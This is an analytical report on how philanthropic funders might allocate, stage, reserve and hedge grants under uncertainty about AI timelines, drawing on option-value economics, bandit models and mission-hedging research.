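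The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative created a spin-off for its own criminal justice work in 2021, with $350 million over five years. Inside Philanthropy's *Over $83 Million Out the Door in Eighteen Months* reports that the spin-off had sent out over $83 million after eighteen months. Both funders treated the exit as a multi-year commitment. *How MacArthur Wound Down Its Funding in Mexico After 36 Years* similarly describes good exit plans as including grants that decline over several years and introductions to other funders. MacArthur completed its withdrawal from Mexico at the end of 2020.

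The exits that Good Ventures announced in June 2024 were smaller but more disruptive for some grantees. Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommended grants in 2023, so 5% would be roughly $29 million a year. It said that each additional cause took up its leaders' time and energy, and stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Because a cause takes up that time and energy however small its grants are, a funder has good reason to leave small causes entirely instead of trimming all of them.

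Several grantees described the effects in reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80 to 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, under a grant that ran to the end of 2025. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, promised to cover the gap for about a year afterward. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had secured money for its insect work through 2026 but not for its other work on invertebrates and wild animals. Insect welfare scientists had replaced only part of their lost funding.

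Long notice of a funding cut mostly delayed the damage to grantees that depended heavily on one funder. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on wild animal welfare, got about half its budget from Open Philanthropy. Its $6 million grant continued until June 2026, which gave it two years' notice. It still expected to cut its funding for academic researchers by 50 to 80% while keeping most or all of its own staff. The Navigation Fund promised it about $1 million, enough to keep it operating for only three to six more months.

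Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In 2024 it would not fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but by October 2025, sixteen months later, it was open to such grants again. Meanwhile, Rethink Priorities had reported losing significant funding for its work on digital sentience. Good Ventures probably couldn't have predicted how soon its view would change, but the reversal shows why a funder estimating the cost of leaving a field should include the chance that it will return.

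Flexible funding can be especially hard for non-profits to replace when a foundation leaves or changes strategy. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) surveyed non-profits that had lost funding this way. They struggled to find another source for the money when the foundation's last grant was for general operating support. The survey included only 18 such non-profits, all from one organisation's membership.

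The Gates Foundation, for example, plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030, including some vacancies it may leave unfilled, to keep operating costs within a cap of $1.25 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that it will make the cuts in steps and review them every year, while increasing its budgets for vaccines, women's health, AI and other programmes. The cuts average at most about 100 positions a year, or 4% of the original total. The yearly review lets the foundation slow down or stop if circumstances change, which a single large round of layoffs would not.

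Exits that follow a change in AI timelines might cost more than these did. Just Impact and the animal charities found replacement funding partly because other donors hadn't changed their minds at the same time. A widely read AI forecast could lead several funders to leave the same global health programme at once, and a funder that expects transformative AI within three years will be reluctant to spend those years on a gradual exit. But most health funders don't set their budgets by AI timelines, so a malaria charity may find new supporters more easily than a shrimp welfare charity. Before announcing an exit, the imaginary funder should find out how much of each grantee's budget it provides and whether the likely replacement funders are reading the same forecasts.

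## How the speed of learning changes the best policy

In the last section, a funder whose credence would never change again should have started an AI programme at 55%, while one that expected a 10-point revision within a year should have waited until its credence reached 63%. The prospect of learning more can be a reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on how soon and how reliably the evidence will show which timeline is true, and on how much value would be lost by waiting.

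### Option value

Economists first worked this out for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered someone who can develop a tract of land now or decide later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much later generations will value wilderness. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both analyses found that people who plan with today's expected values, as if they would never learn more, are too quick to develop.

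Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the next period, and wild land will be worth 16 or nothing with equal probability. The expected value of wild land is 8, so a planner who can't learn more should develop. A planner who will learn the value first can keep the land wild if it turns out to be worth 16 and develop it if not, for an average of 13. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the difference in general form. If *D* is the later value of developed land and *W* that of wild land, then

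option value = E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*]).

Here the option value is 13 − 10 = 3, so developing today is worthwhile only if it brings more than 3 in extra benefit in the meantime. Option value is never negative, because choosing after the news is on average at least as good as choosing before it. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the planner in the example cares only about the average.

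According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility, and an opportunity to learn. A funder would have no reason to wait for news if it could get all its money back at any time, or if it expected no news.

### A programme that can start now or next year

A hypothetical AI-risk programme costs 10 and yields 30 if timelines are short, or nothing if they are long. If the funder thinks short timelines are 40% likely, starting now has an expected net value of 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2.

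The funder could instead wait a year, but a late start yields only 18. Write *q* for the probability that it learns the truth within that year. If it learns that timelines are short, it starts the programme and gains 18 − 10 = 8. If it learns that they are long, it keeps its money. If it learns nothing, a late start would be worth 0.4 × 18 − 10 = −2.8, so it doesn't start. Waiting is therefore worth

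*q* × 0.4 × 8 = 3.2*q*,

which is more than 2 only if *q* exceeds 0.625. A funder that sees an even chance of a clear answer within the year should start now, even though it thinks the programme will more likely than not turn out to be useless.

Suppose *q* is 1. Compared with starting now, waiting saves the cost of 10 in the 60% of cases where timelines are long, an expected saving of 6. It loses 12 units of benefit in the 40% of cases where timelines are short, an expected loss of 4.8. Waiting is therefore better by 1.2 on average.

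Next suppose the funder can recover a fraction *r* of the cost if it starts now and then learns that timelines are long. It might have hired people who can move to other work, or rented an office instead of buying one. Recovery adds *q* × 0.6 × 10*r* to the value of starting now, which becomes

2 + 6*qr*.

At *q* = 1, waiting saves only 6(1 − *r*), which is less than the 4.8 lost through delay once *r* exceeds 0.2. So if it can recover more than a fifth of the cost, starting now is better however fast the funder learns.

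The value of a late start matters just as much. If a late start yields only 12, waiting is worth 0.8*q*, which is less than 2 even if the funder is certain to learn the truth and can recover nothing. The funder should wait if the chance of learning the truth is above the value in the table.

| Share of the cost it can recover | Late start yields 12 | Late start yields 18 | Late start yields 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
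| None | Never wait | 62.5% | 36% |
| 10% | Never wait | 77% | 40% |
| 20% | Never wait | Never better to wait | 45% |
| 50% | Never wait | Never wait | 77% |

At this credence, the funder shouldn't wait if the late yield is below 15, which means that a year's delay destroys more than half of the programme's benefit. A higher credence also favours starting now. With a late yield of 18 and no recovery, a funder that will never learn more should start if its credence is above 33%, and one that is certain to learn the truth within a year should start if its credence is above 45%. Learning speed therefore matters only to funders whose credence is between 33% and 45%.

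Economists use "option value" for two quantities, which differ in this example although Fisher argued that they are formally equivalent. The first is the value of learning to somebody who has already decided to wait. At *q* = 1, it is 3.2, because learning raises the value of waiting from zero to 3.2. The second, which comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, is what the right to postpone adds to the whole decision. It is 1.2 here, because a funder without that right could still start now and gain 2. A funder deciding how much to pay to keep a decision open for a year needs this second quantity. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws the same distinction between the value of learning and the net value of waiting.

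### How much to commit

So far the choice has been all or nothing, but most funders can also start a programme at half size. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose any amount. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives the standard test for such cases.

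Epstein's decision-maker commits an amount *x*, then receives some news, then makes another choice. Write *π* for the beliefs held after the news, and *J*(*x*, *π*) for the most good the decision-maker can then expect to do. The test concerns the slope of *J* in *x*, which is the later value of having committed a little more:

- if this slope is a concave function of *π* (its graph bends downwards), better news means a smaller commitment now;
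- if it is convex (the graph bends upwards), better news means a larger one;
- if it is neither, the effect can go either way.

The reason is that more informative news spreads later beliefs further apart without changing their average. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average output, so the last unit committed is no longer worth its cost.

Suppose a funder can hire an extra researcher now or wait until next year, when hiring would cost 10. The researcher's work will be worth 15 if timelines are short and 3 if they are long, with even odds. If the funder will learn nothing before next year, hiring early is worth 9, the expected value of the work. If it will learn the truth by then, hiring early is worth only 10 in the short case, because the funder could otherwise hire next year for 10, and 3 in the long case, for an average of 6.5. The prospect of learning therefore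 lowers the most that the funder should pay to hire early from 9 to 6.5. In Epstein's version, a producer can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one, and should order fewer early if it expects better information.

Another of Epstein's examples shows that some news is irrelevant to the first decision. A planner can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. Expecting better information is a reason to pave less now only if some possible news would make the planner wish they had more farmland and other news wouldn't. Similarly, a funder that would want to expand its AI programme after every plausible report next year has no reason to start smaller because a report is coming.

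The test also applies to a fund's spending rate. Epstein considers a saver who will learn more about the return on savings, with the isoelastic returns to spending used earlier in this report. Better information makes saved money more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also lets the saver do equally well later with less money, which is a reason to spend more now. The saver should save more if *η* is below 1 and less if *η* is above 1. The two effects cancel if returns are logarithmic (*η* = 1).

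The same pattern holds for a funder that is unsure of the AI hazard. Suppose it considers yearly hazards of 20% and 3% equally likely, with a discount rate of 2% and investment returns of 5%. When *η* is 0.5, it should spend about 13% of its fund in the first year if it will never learn which hazard is right, and about 11% if it will find out within the year. With logarithmic returns, it should spend 8.1% in either case. How fast a funder should spend therefore depends much less on the speed of learning than on the forecast.

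Learning sooner and being more certain today both help the decision-maker, but Epstein found no general relation between their effects on the first decision. A funder therefore can't assume that a forecast with a narrower range and a promise of better data next year should lead it to make the same change.

Economists disagree about how often better information should make people commit less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it should do so more often than Epstein's results suggest. They show that several conditions others had treated as necessary are only sufficient, so a case that fails them may still show the effect. They also measure flexibility differently, by how close the first choice is to the one that would leave the next choice unrestricted. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for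 the Future, adds that the effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift spending between periods (a high *η*). The estimates of *η* for philanthropic causes in this report are mostly below 1, so this exception probably doesn't matter much for a funder.

### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Climate policy is the best-studied case in which both action and inaction are hard to undo. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposing effects of expecting to learn more. Because greenhouse gases accumulate, someone who expects to learn more might emit less in the meantime. But because pollution-control equipment is a sunk cost, they might also build less of it until they know how bad the damage will be.

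Several economists had assumed that the first of these considerations dominates, and therefore that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more now. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle the matter. They derived their own condition and then added learning to an existing empirical model. In the working-paper version, they report that for most parameter values, the prospect of better information about damage is a reason to cut emissions *less* now.

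That result depends on their model of the climate, so a funder can't simply apply it to AI. The need to count both kinds of irreversibility still applies, though. A funder may be unable to recover money spent on an AI programme, but it also can't recover a year in which a new field could have trained its first researchers.

Faster learning can also be a reason to commit *more* now. Suppose the earlier programme, which costs 10 and yields 30 under short timelines, would yield 12 if started late. The funder has 30% credence in short timelines and can recover half of the cost if it stops. Let *q* be the chance of learning the truth within the year. Starting now is worth 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1 before recovery, and recovery adds *q* × 0.7 × 5, or 3.5*q*. Waiting is worth *q* × 0.3 × (12 − 10), or 0.6*q*. If *q* is 20%, starting now is worth −0.3 and the funder should wait. If *q* is 50%, starting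 now is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.3, so the funder should start, because it is likely enough to find out in time whether to stop and recover half of the cost.

### Learning that comes only from doing

The example assumes that the funder learns equally fast whether or not it starts the programme. This is roughly true of timelines, because AI companies will release new models, and METR will measure them, whatever one health or AI-safety funder does. But a funder that waits learns much less about many other things it needs to know, such as whether a new field can absorb money or whether its grantees can influence policy.

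van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, use this point against a familiar argument for delay. Climate sceptics say that governments shouldn't act until they know what causes warming. But cutting emissions would itself provide evidence about the cause, since the climate should respond if emissions are responsible. Raising emissions would provide evidence too, but it would be harder to undo. Under some conditions, sceptics should even argue for lower emissions than believers do, because they have more to learn.

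When people can learn from one another's attempts, each has a reason to wait and use what others learn. *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2024) models people deciding when to adopt a new technology while public feedback arrives gradually. Acting earlier speeds up learning for everyone, but people deciding alone ignore the value of that information to others. Funders have the same reason to wait before trying a new cause. A large funder that tries one and publishes its results will do more good than its own grants achieve directly, because others can learn from those results.

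### When a small stake pays for itself

Economists use bandit models, named after slot machines, to study learning by doing. A player chooses among several machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. Each pull brings a payout and some evidence about that arm, so it can be worth pulling an arm that looks worse in case it turns out to be better.

Suppose a known cause does 1 unit of good a year with the funder's whole budget. A new cause would do 2 units with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and a year's trial would reveal which. Each year's results count 10% less than the previous year's. Without learning, the funder should choose the new cause only if *p* is above 50%. But a trial costs one year of reduced results and, if it succeeds, brings an extra unit every year afterwards, which is worth 9 in total. The trial breaks even when

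1 − 2*p* = 9*p*,

which gives a *p* of 9%. So a funder might reasonably spend a year on a cause that it thinks will probably fail.

Reversal costs and short timelines both weaken this argument. In the table, the switching costs are 2 units to move the whole budget into the new cause and 1 unit to move it back. The last two rows add a 20% yearly chance that transformative AI arrives and ends the benefits of both causes. Each figure is the lowest *p* at which the funder should enter the new cause.

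| Situation | Trial reveals nothing | Year's trial with the whole budget | Year's trial with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching costs | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Switching costs | 60% | 33% | 5% |
| No switching costs, 20% hazard | 50% | 22% | 4% |
| Switching costs, 20% hazard | 78% | 70% | 24% |

When there are switching costs and the hazard is high, a trial with the whole budget is hardly easier to justify than a permanent move, because the funder has few years left to use what it learns. A trial with a tenth of the budget is still worthwhile at a 24% chance of success. That figure assumes that a small trial is as informative as a large one and that the switching cost is proportional to the money moved. A trial too small to attract good staff would reveal little, and one that needs its own office and strategy review would have more than a tenth of the switching cost of a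 full-budget trial.

When switching between arms is free, a player can solve a bandit problem by giving each arm a score, called the Gittins index, and always pulling the arm with the highest score. The index is the smallest one-off payment that a player with only that arm would accept to give it up for good. It depends only on the arm and the discount rate, so a funder could in principle score global health without knowing anything about AI risk.

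Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no such score exists once switching is costly, even if every switch costs the same. The value of staying with the current arm depends partly on whether the player might want to come back after leaving. A high cost of returning is a reason to stay when the alternative is uncertain, because the player may well want to return, but it is irrelevant when the alternative has a known payout, because a player who leaves for it won't return. The same arm therefore needs different scores against different alternatives.

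When a cause's results are certain, adjusting for the switching cost is easy. A cause that is already funded keeps its full value, and an unfunded one loses the yearly interest on the switching cost. With a discount rate of 10% a year and a switching cost of 2, an unfunded cause that does 1 unit of good a year counts as if it did 0.8. Banks and Sundaram's result means that a funder can't extend this method to uncertain causes by scoring each one separately and moving to the one with the highest score. It has to compare whole plans, including what it would do if the new cause did worse than expected.

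Scores are still valid if a funder pays only the first time it enters a cause and can later return for free, as might happen if the main expense is learning about the field. For the general problem, *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* uses one index for continuing with a project and another for switching to it. Together, the two indices describe part of the best policy.

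### When the lessons expire

A trial is worth less if its results soon go out of date. In the example without switching costs, suppose there is no AI hazard but a 20% chance each year that the successful new cause stops being better than the old one. If the funder then returns to the old cause for good, the trial again needs a 22% chance of success instead of 9%.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study this problem for a monopolist that doesn't know how much customers will buy at each price, while demand switches at random. They find two very different patterns. In one, the firm experiments heavily and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually gets trapped in a narrow range of actions. Which pattern is best depends on the discount rate and how often demand switches, and a small change in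 either can abruptly shift the best policy from one pattern to the other.

A related study of two competing firms, *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly* (1999), found that firms are most likely to experiment when conditions change at a moderate rate. If nothing changes, they eventually know all they need to, and if everything changes quickly, they can't use what they learn.

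These models suggest comparing trials by how long their results will stay informative. Results from a pilot that tests a particular prompt or monitoring tool on today's AI models might be obsolete within months. A pilot that shows whether a team can recruit good researchers, or whether health ministries will accept a new kind of grant, should stay informative for longer. Funders also risk falling into the trap in Keller and Rady's model. A funder that has left a cause stops hearing from its grantees and may never notice that the cause has become a good use of money again.

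### What a better timeline is worth

A funder can also pay for information about timelines, such as forecasts or evaluations like METR's, but this is worthwhile only if the information might change what the funder does. In the worked example with a late yield of 18 and no recovery, raising *q* from 50% to 60% is worth nothing, because the funder should start now in either case. Raising it from 70% to 80% is worth 0.32.

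Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, quantifies this using an extension of the spending model from Cook and Corlouer. The funder is unsure whether timelines are short, with a median of 2027, or medium, with a median of 2039. Cook calculates the best spending schedule for each, then tests how well each schedule does if the other timeline turns out to be right. He scores schedules by the probability that AGI goes well, reduced slightly to account for other catastrophes.

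| Schedule followed | Result if timelines are short | Result if timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder that is wrongly certain of medium timelines gains 20% by correcting its mistake (from 0.178 to 0.213), and one that is wrongly certain of short timelines gains 35%. Cook's summary instead gives 40% for medium timelines and 20% for short ones. The detailed results are more likely to be right, because Cook concludes in the same post that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from better estimates. A funder that spends its money too early can't get it back, while one that starts too slowly can still speed up if AI hasn't arrived.

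Cook and Corlouer's second model tracks a community's capacity instead of its money. In this model, correcting a mistaken belief in medium timelines yields a gain of a little under 20%, while correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines yields around 45%. Building capacity has high returns in the model, so stopping too soon loses a lot of value.

These gains compare being certain of one case with being certain of the other, and few funders are certain. For a funder who thinks the two cases equally likely, the table's figures give an average of 0.175 for following the medium schedule whatever happens and 0.1925 for knowing the truth in advance, which is 10% better. A schedule designed for the mixture must do at least as well as the medium one, so the gain from perfect knowledge is at most 10%. In a model where the result is the chance that AGI goes well, a 10% gain would still justify a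 good deal of research, but real forecasting provides far less than perfect knowledge.

In Cook's model, a change in credence of less than 10 percentage points brings little or no gain, and even going from 40% to 60% brings very little. This fits the earlier finding that a slightly wrong split causes only a tiny loss. A funder therefore gains more from looking for evidence that could move its credence a long way than from arguing over whether it should be 45% or 50%.

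Cook's calculation uses the same guessed inputs and single funder as the model it extends, and assumes that this funder follows the best schedule. In 2022, Cook thought the community was spending much less than even medium timelines justified. If so, spending an extra dollar soon was a good idea on either timeline, and funders didn't need a better forecast to justify it. For a funder deciding now, the two medians correspond to roughly 2031 and 2043.

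### Waiting for certainty

Ord argues in the Forethought essay on broad timelines that "we can't just wait until the uncertainty is resolved". He thinks it is very unlikely to be resolved before the events arrive, when only hurried and blunt responses will be left. In the terms of the worked example, *q* is low while there is still time to act, and a late start yields very little by the time *q* is high.

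The arrival of AGI may not be a clear event. Ord compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud. The cloud has an obvious edge from below, but the mist thickens so gradually on the way up that the hikers can't agree on when they entered it. Some people already argue that today's AI is AGI. A funder that plans to wait for certainty before acting might therefore spend years debating whether AGI has arrived.

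Evidence can be worth waiting for without giving the funder certainty, as long as it could change the funder's decision. In the example, a late start that yields 18 is worth its cost once the funder's credence in short timelines passes 56%. If a report has a 60% chance of appearing under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones, seeing it would raise the credence from 40% to 67%, enough to justify a late start. Waiting for that report is worth 0.72 units, much less than the 2 units from starting now. A report as noisy as METR's was earlier assumed to be would raise the credence from 40% to only 53%, so waiting for it would be worth nothing.

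Waiting longer doesn't help much either. If each year's delay destroys 40% of the programme's benefit, a start after two years yields 10.8, barely more than the cost. The option to wait a second year lowers the required yearly chance of learning the truth only from 62.5% to about 60%. At the hazards used earlier, another year without transformative AI lowers the funder's credence in short timelines from 40% to 35%, which is no reason to start late. If AI does arrive, the funder learns that timelines were short too late to use the information. The range of likely dates may also widen while the funder waits, as the forecasts in this report have shown.

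Ord's argument is therefore strong for work that has to be ready before AI arrives. It is weaker for work that does most of its good if timelines are long. Suppose another programme costs 10 and yields 20 if timelines are long, which the funder thinks is 60% likely, and nothing if they are short. Starting now is again worth 2. But a year's delay might reduce the yield only to 19, because the programme has decades in which to pay off. A late start is then worth 0.6 × 19 − 10 = 1.4 even if the funder has learned nothing, and 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 if it has learned the truth. Waiting is worth

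1.4 + 4*q*,

so it beats starting now once *q* passes 15%.

The two programmes are equally valuable today, but the funder should wait on one only if the chance of getting an answer is at least 62.5%, while a 15% chance is enough for the other. A funder that applies one "wait and see" policy to its whole budget will probably get one of them wrong. Ten-year health research and slow field-building can often wait a year for better evidence about timelines. Safety work aimed at the next few years usually can't wait for the forecasts to agree, because they may not do so until AI has arrived.

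## Reserves, hedges and switching rules set in advance

A funder that can't wait for the forecasts to agree can still make it easier to change its plans later. It can hold money back, release grants in stages, pay for work that is useful on several timelines, own investments that gain when timelines shorten, or write down in advance what would make it shift its funding.

### Reserves and staged grants

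Suppose the imaginary funder leaves 10 million of this year's 100 million uncommitted. If it comes to think short timelines are much more likely next year, it can put the reserve into AI-risk work instead of pulling 10 million out of existing health programmes. In the earlier example, moving committed money wasted nearly 0.4 million of every million moved, so the reserve would save almost 4 million.

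In return, the funder delays spending the money by a year. With a 2% discount rate and a 5% investment return, the 10 million is worth about 9.8 million a year later if the AI hazard is 5%, and about 8.2 million if it is 20%. At the 5% hazard, which fits a funder with long timelines, the reserve is worth holding if the funder sees more than a 6% chance of needing it. That chance has to be nearly 50% at the 20% hazard, which fits a funder that already thinks AI is close.

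Staging keeps part of a grant in reserve. Take the programme that costs 10 and yields 30 if timelines are short, which the funder thinks is 40% likely. Starting it at once was worth 2. If the funder pays 4 now and 6 after a review in a year, it saves the 6 whenever the review shows that timelines are long. With a probability *q* of learning the truth by then, the programme is worth

2 + 0.6 × 6*q* = 2 + 3.6*q*,

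or 3.8 if *q* is 50%.

That assumes the grantee does equally good work on one year's money, which is doubtful. Good candidates hesitate to take a job that might end at a review, and a cautious director will save money instead of hiring. If staging lowers the programme's yield by a fraction *s*, the funder loses 12*s*, so staging is worthwhile only if *s* is less than 0.3*q*. If *q* is 50%, the funder can accept a loss of up to 15% of the yield, but if *q* is 20%, only 6%. A year of news is rarely enough to tell which timeline is true, so timelines alone are a weak reason to stage a grant. Doubts about whether a team can deliver are a better reason, since a year's work reveals a lot about the team's ability.

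A renewal only 30 days late drove some people away from the American biomedical laboratories described earlier, so a funder should finish its review well before the money runs out. It could also make a rolling grant, in which each annual review decides on funding for the year after next. The grantee then always knows its income at least a year ahead, and a funder that changes its mind pays for one more year of work it no longer prefers.

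### Work for more than one timeline

Some projects do fairly well whichever timeline is right. Suppose one project does 10 units of good if timelines are short and 2 if they are long, a second does the reverse, and a third does 7 either way. The third is the best choice at any credence in short timelines between 37.5% and 62.5%, and a funder whose beliefs stay in that range never needs to move its money. But if the third project did only 5 units, it would never be worth funding despite being useful on both timelines, because splitting the money equally between the other two gives 6 either way.

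The alternative is to assign parts of the portfolio to different timelines. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by doing somewhat more work on that scenario than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

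Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on the AI transition. He thinks they hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole portfolio of work, but he hears many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He gives two examples of what slow projects can achieve. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners. Both are successes picked in hindsight, though, and many new fields never grow.

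People who plan mainly for the next year or two reply that the slow projects will finish too late. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align one. They say using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right, a research field that matures in 2036 will contribute nothing. A single researcher or small organisation can't divide its work among several timelines as a foundation can, and may do better to pick one date and plan for it.

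Whether a portfolio is a hedge or a bet depends on the probability of early arrival, and the funder can check this. With logarithmic returns, the best share for work that helps only if AI comes early is

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of early arrival and *L* is how much more good a dollar does in that case. At Ord's probability of about 20% for the next five years, a funder that gives 60% of its money to early arrival is acting as if *L* were 6, which is hard to defend. At a probability of 50%, the same portfolio needs an *L* of only 1.5. So Ord's complaint could have been right about specialists in March without applying to someone who accepts the November forecasts. Even at 65%, the top of Lifland and colleagues' range for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, an *L* of 1.5 leaves about a quarter of the money for later arrival.

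### Investments that gain when timelines shorten

A funder with an endowment can also try to invest so that it has more money in the scenarios where it needs money most. Roth Tran (2017) calls this mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* The standard example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and buys tobacco shares. If smoking rises, the foundation has more work to do, but its shares also gain value, so it has more money for that work.

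In Roth Tran's model, a foundation chooses its investments, a shock changes both their returns and the size of the problem, and the foundation then spends what it has. Write *V* for the marginal value of its money after the shock, and *r* for an investment's return. Moving a dollar from investment *k* to investment *j* adds

Cov(*V*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + E[*V*] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ].

The covariance is positive if *j* does better than *k* when money is most useful. The remaining term is the difference in expected returns.

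Suppose timelines are equally likely to shorten or lengthen next year, and the funder's money does 2 units of good per million if they shorten and 1 if they lengthen. An ordinary fund returns 5% either way. AI shares gain 50% if timelines shorten and lose 40% if they lengthen, so they also return 5% on average. A million invested in the ordinary fund does 1.575 units of good on average. A million invested in AI shares does 1.8, and the difference of 0.225 is the covariance between the shares' return and the good done per million spent.

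One of the example's two generous assumptions is that money does more good when timelines shorten. Roth Tran says a bigger problem might make money more useful, either because each extra unit of harm may be worse than the last or because the foundation's work may remove a fixed fraction of the harm. With AI, an extra dollar could instead do less good when timelines shorten, so the hedge would pay out at the wrong time. This would happen if the field can't absorb more money before 2027, or if *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* is right that faster progress might put enough safety research out of reach.

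The other assumption is that AI shares follow timelines perfectly. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain in the example would fall from 0.225 to 0.045, and AI shares would lose their advantage if their expected return were just 3 percentage points lower. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* finds correlations of about 0.2 in data up to 2022. Across American industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns averaged 0.21. A semiconductor index had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, only slightly higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. The post estimates that a carefully built hedge might reach 0.5 at most.

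The post then compares AI shares with a diversified portfolio that uses borrowed money to take more risk. Which is the better choice depends on how much AI progress varies from year to year, and the post's estimates of that range from 4% to 20%.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging beats a leveraged global portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Less than 10% | No plausible value |

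The post gives a 70% probability that donors to AI safety should not move more money into such a hedge. It allows that a donor who expects AI companies to beat the market might still buy their shares, but as an ordinary investment rather than a hedge. Donors who can't borrow have a better case for hedging.

A philanthropist who buys AI shares as a hedge may also overpay, because other investors' fears have already pushed up the price. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, models ordinary investors who buy AI shares to insure themselves against losing income to AI. In the model, a 1% chance of such a loss each period makes AI shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. A higher risk of extinction shrinks this premium, since nobody would be left to collect on the insurance.

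### The case for divesting

Roth Tran's full model includes six considerations: expected return, market risk, the covariance with the foundation's needs, lost donations, any direct help the investment gives the company, and the foundation's own discomfort. A foundation should divest if the costs outweigh the covariance. Roth Tran finds that direct help to the company is usually small. In one model of pollution, green investors had to make up at least 20% of a firm's investors before their absence would lead it to clean up. Lost donations don't matter to most American foundations either, since 64% received none in 2011.

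The more serious objection for AI is a conflict of interest. Commenters on Todd's *AI stocks could crash* argued that donors with large AI holdings will find reasons to oppose a pause in AI development. Putting the shares in a charitable fund doesn't fully solve this, because people also want to have a billion dollars to give away. Todd replied that if transformative AI starts to arrive, AI companies might go from 5% of the stock market to more than half, so a donor who had sold all their AI shares would miss at least 95% of the returns in the scenarios that matter most. Todd still felt uneasy about it. One commenter doubted that the profits would be much use if they came only months before a catastrophe.

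The conflict is sharper for a funder that supports AI policy, because its AI shares will probably fall if its grantees persuade governments to slow AI down.

Mission hedging also suits a single-cause foundation better than one that moves money between causes. Roth Tran expects a smaller benefit for a foundation with several missions, and told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". The forum post *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* warns that a hedger ties itself financially to one cause. If timelines lengthen, the imaginary funder will want to spend more on health but will have less money to do so.

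### How the hedge did in autumn 2026

AI shares fell that autumn while forecasts of AI timelines moved earlier. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Nvidia fell 9% and AMD 15%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had lost half their value or more since the market's record on 6 October. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. A funder that had put 10 million into CoreWeave in early October as a hedge against short timelines would by then have had at most 5 million left.

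Tech stocks fell because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay the building of data centres. UBS analysts thought construction pauses might put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. Higher interest rates and doubts about the return on AI spending had already weakened the shares. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also links the fall to voters' rejection of data centres.

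One bad autumn doesn't refute mission hedging. Many of these shares had risen enormously beforehand, and a funder that bought years earlier may still have been well ahead. The share prices and the forecasts weren't necessarily inconsistent either. Share prices depend on profits over many years, while the forecasts that moved most were about 2027, and fewer data centres in 2028 could slow AI after that date. Todd had warned that AI shares could crash while capabilities kept advancing, and had calculated from option prices that Nvidia's share price had about a 15% chance of halving in any given year.

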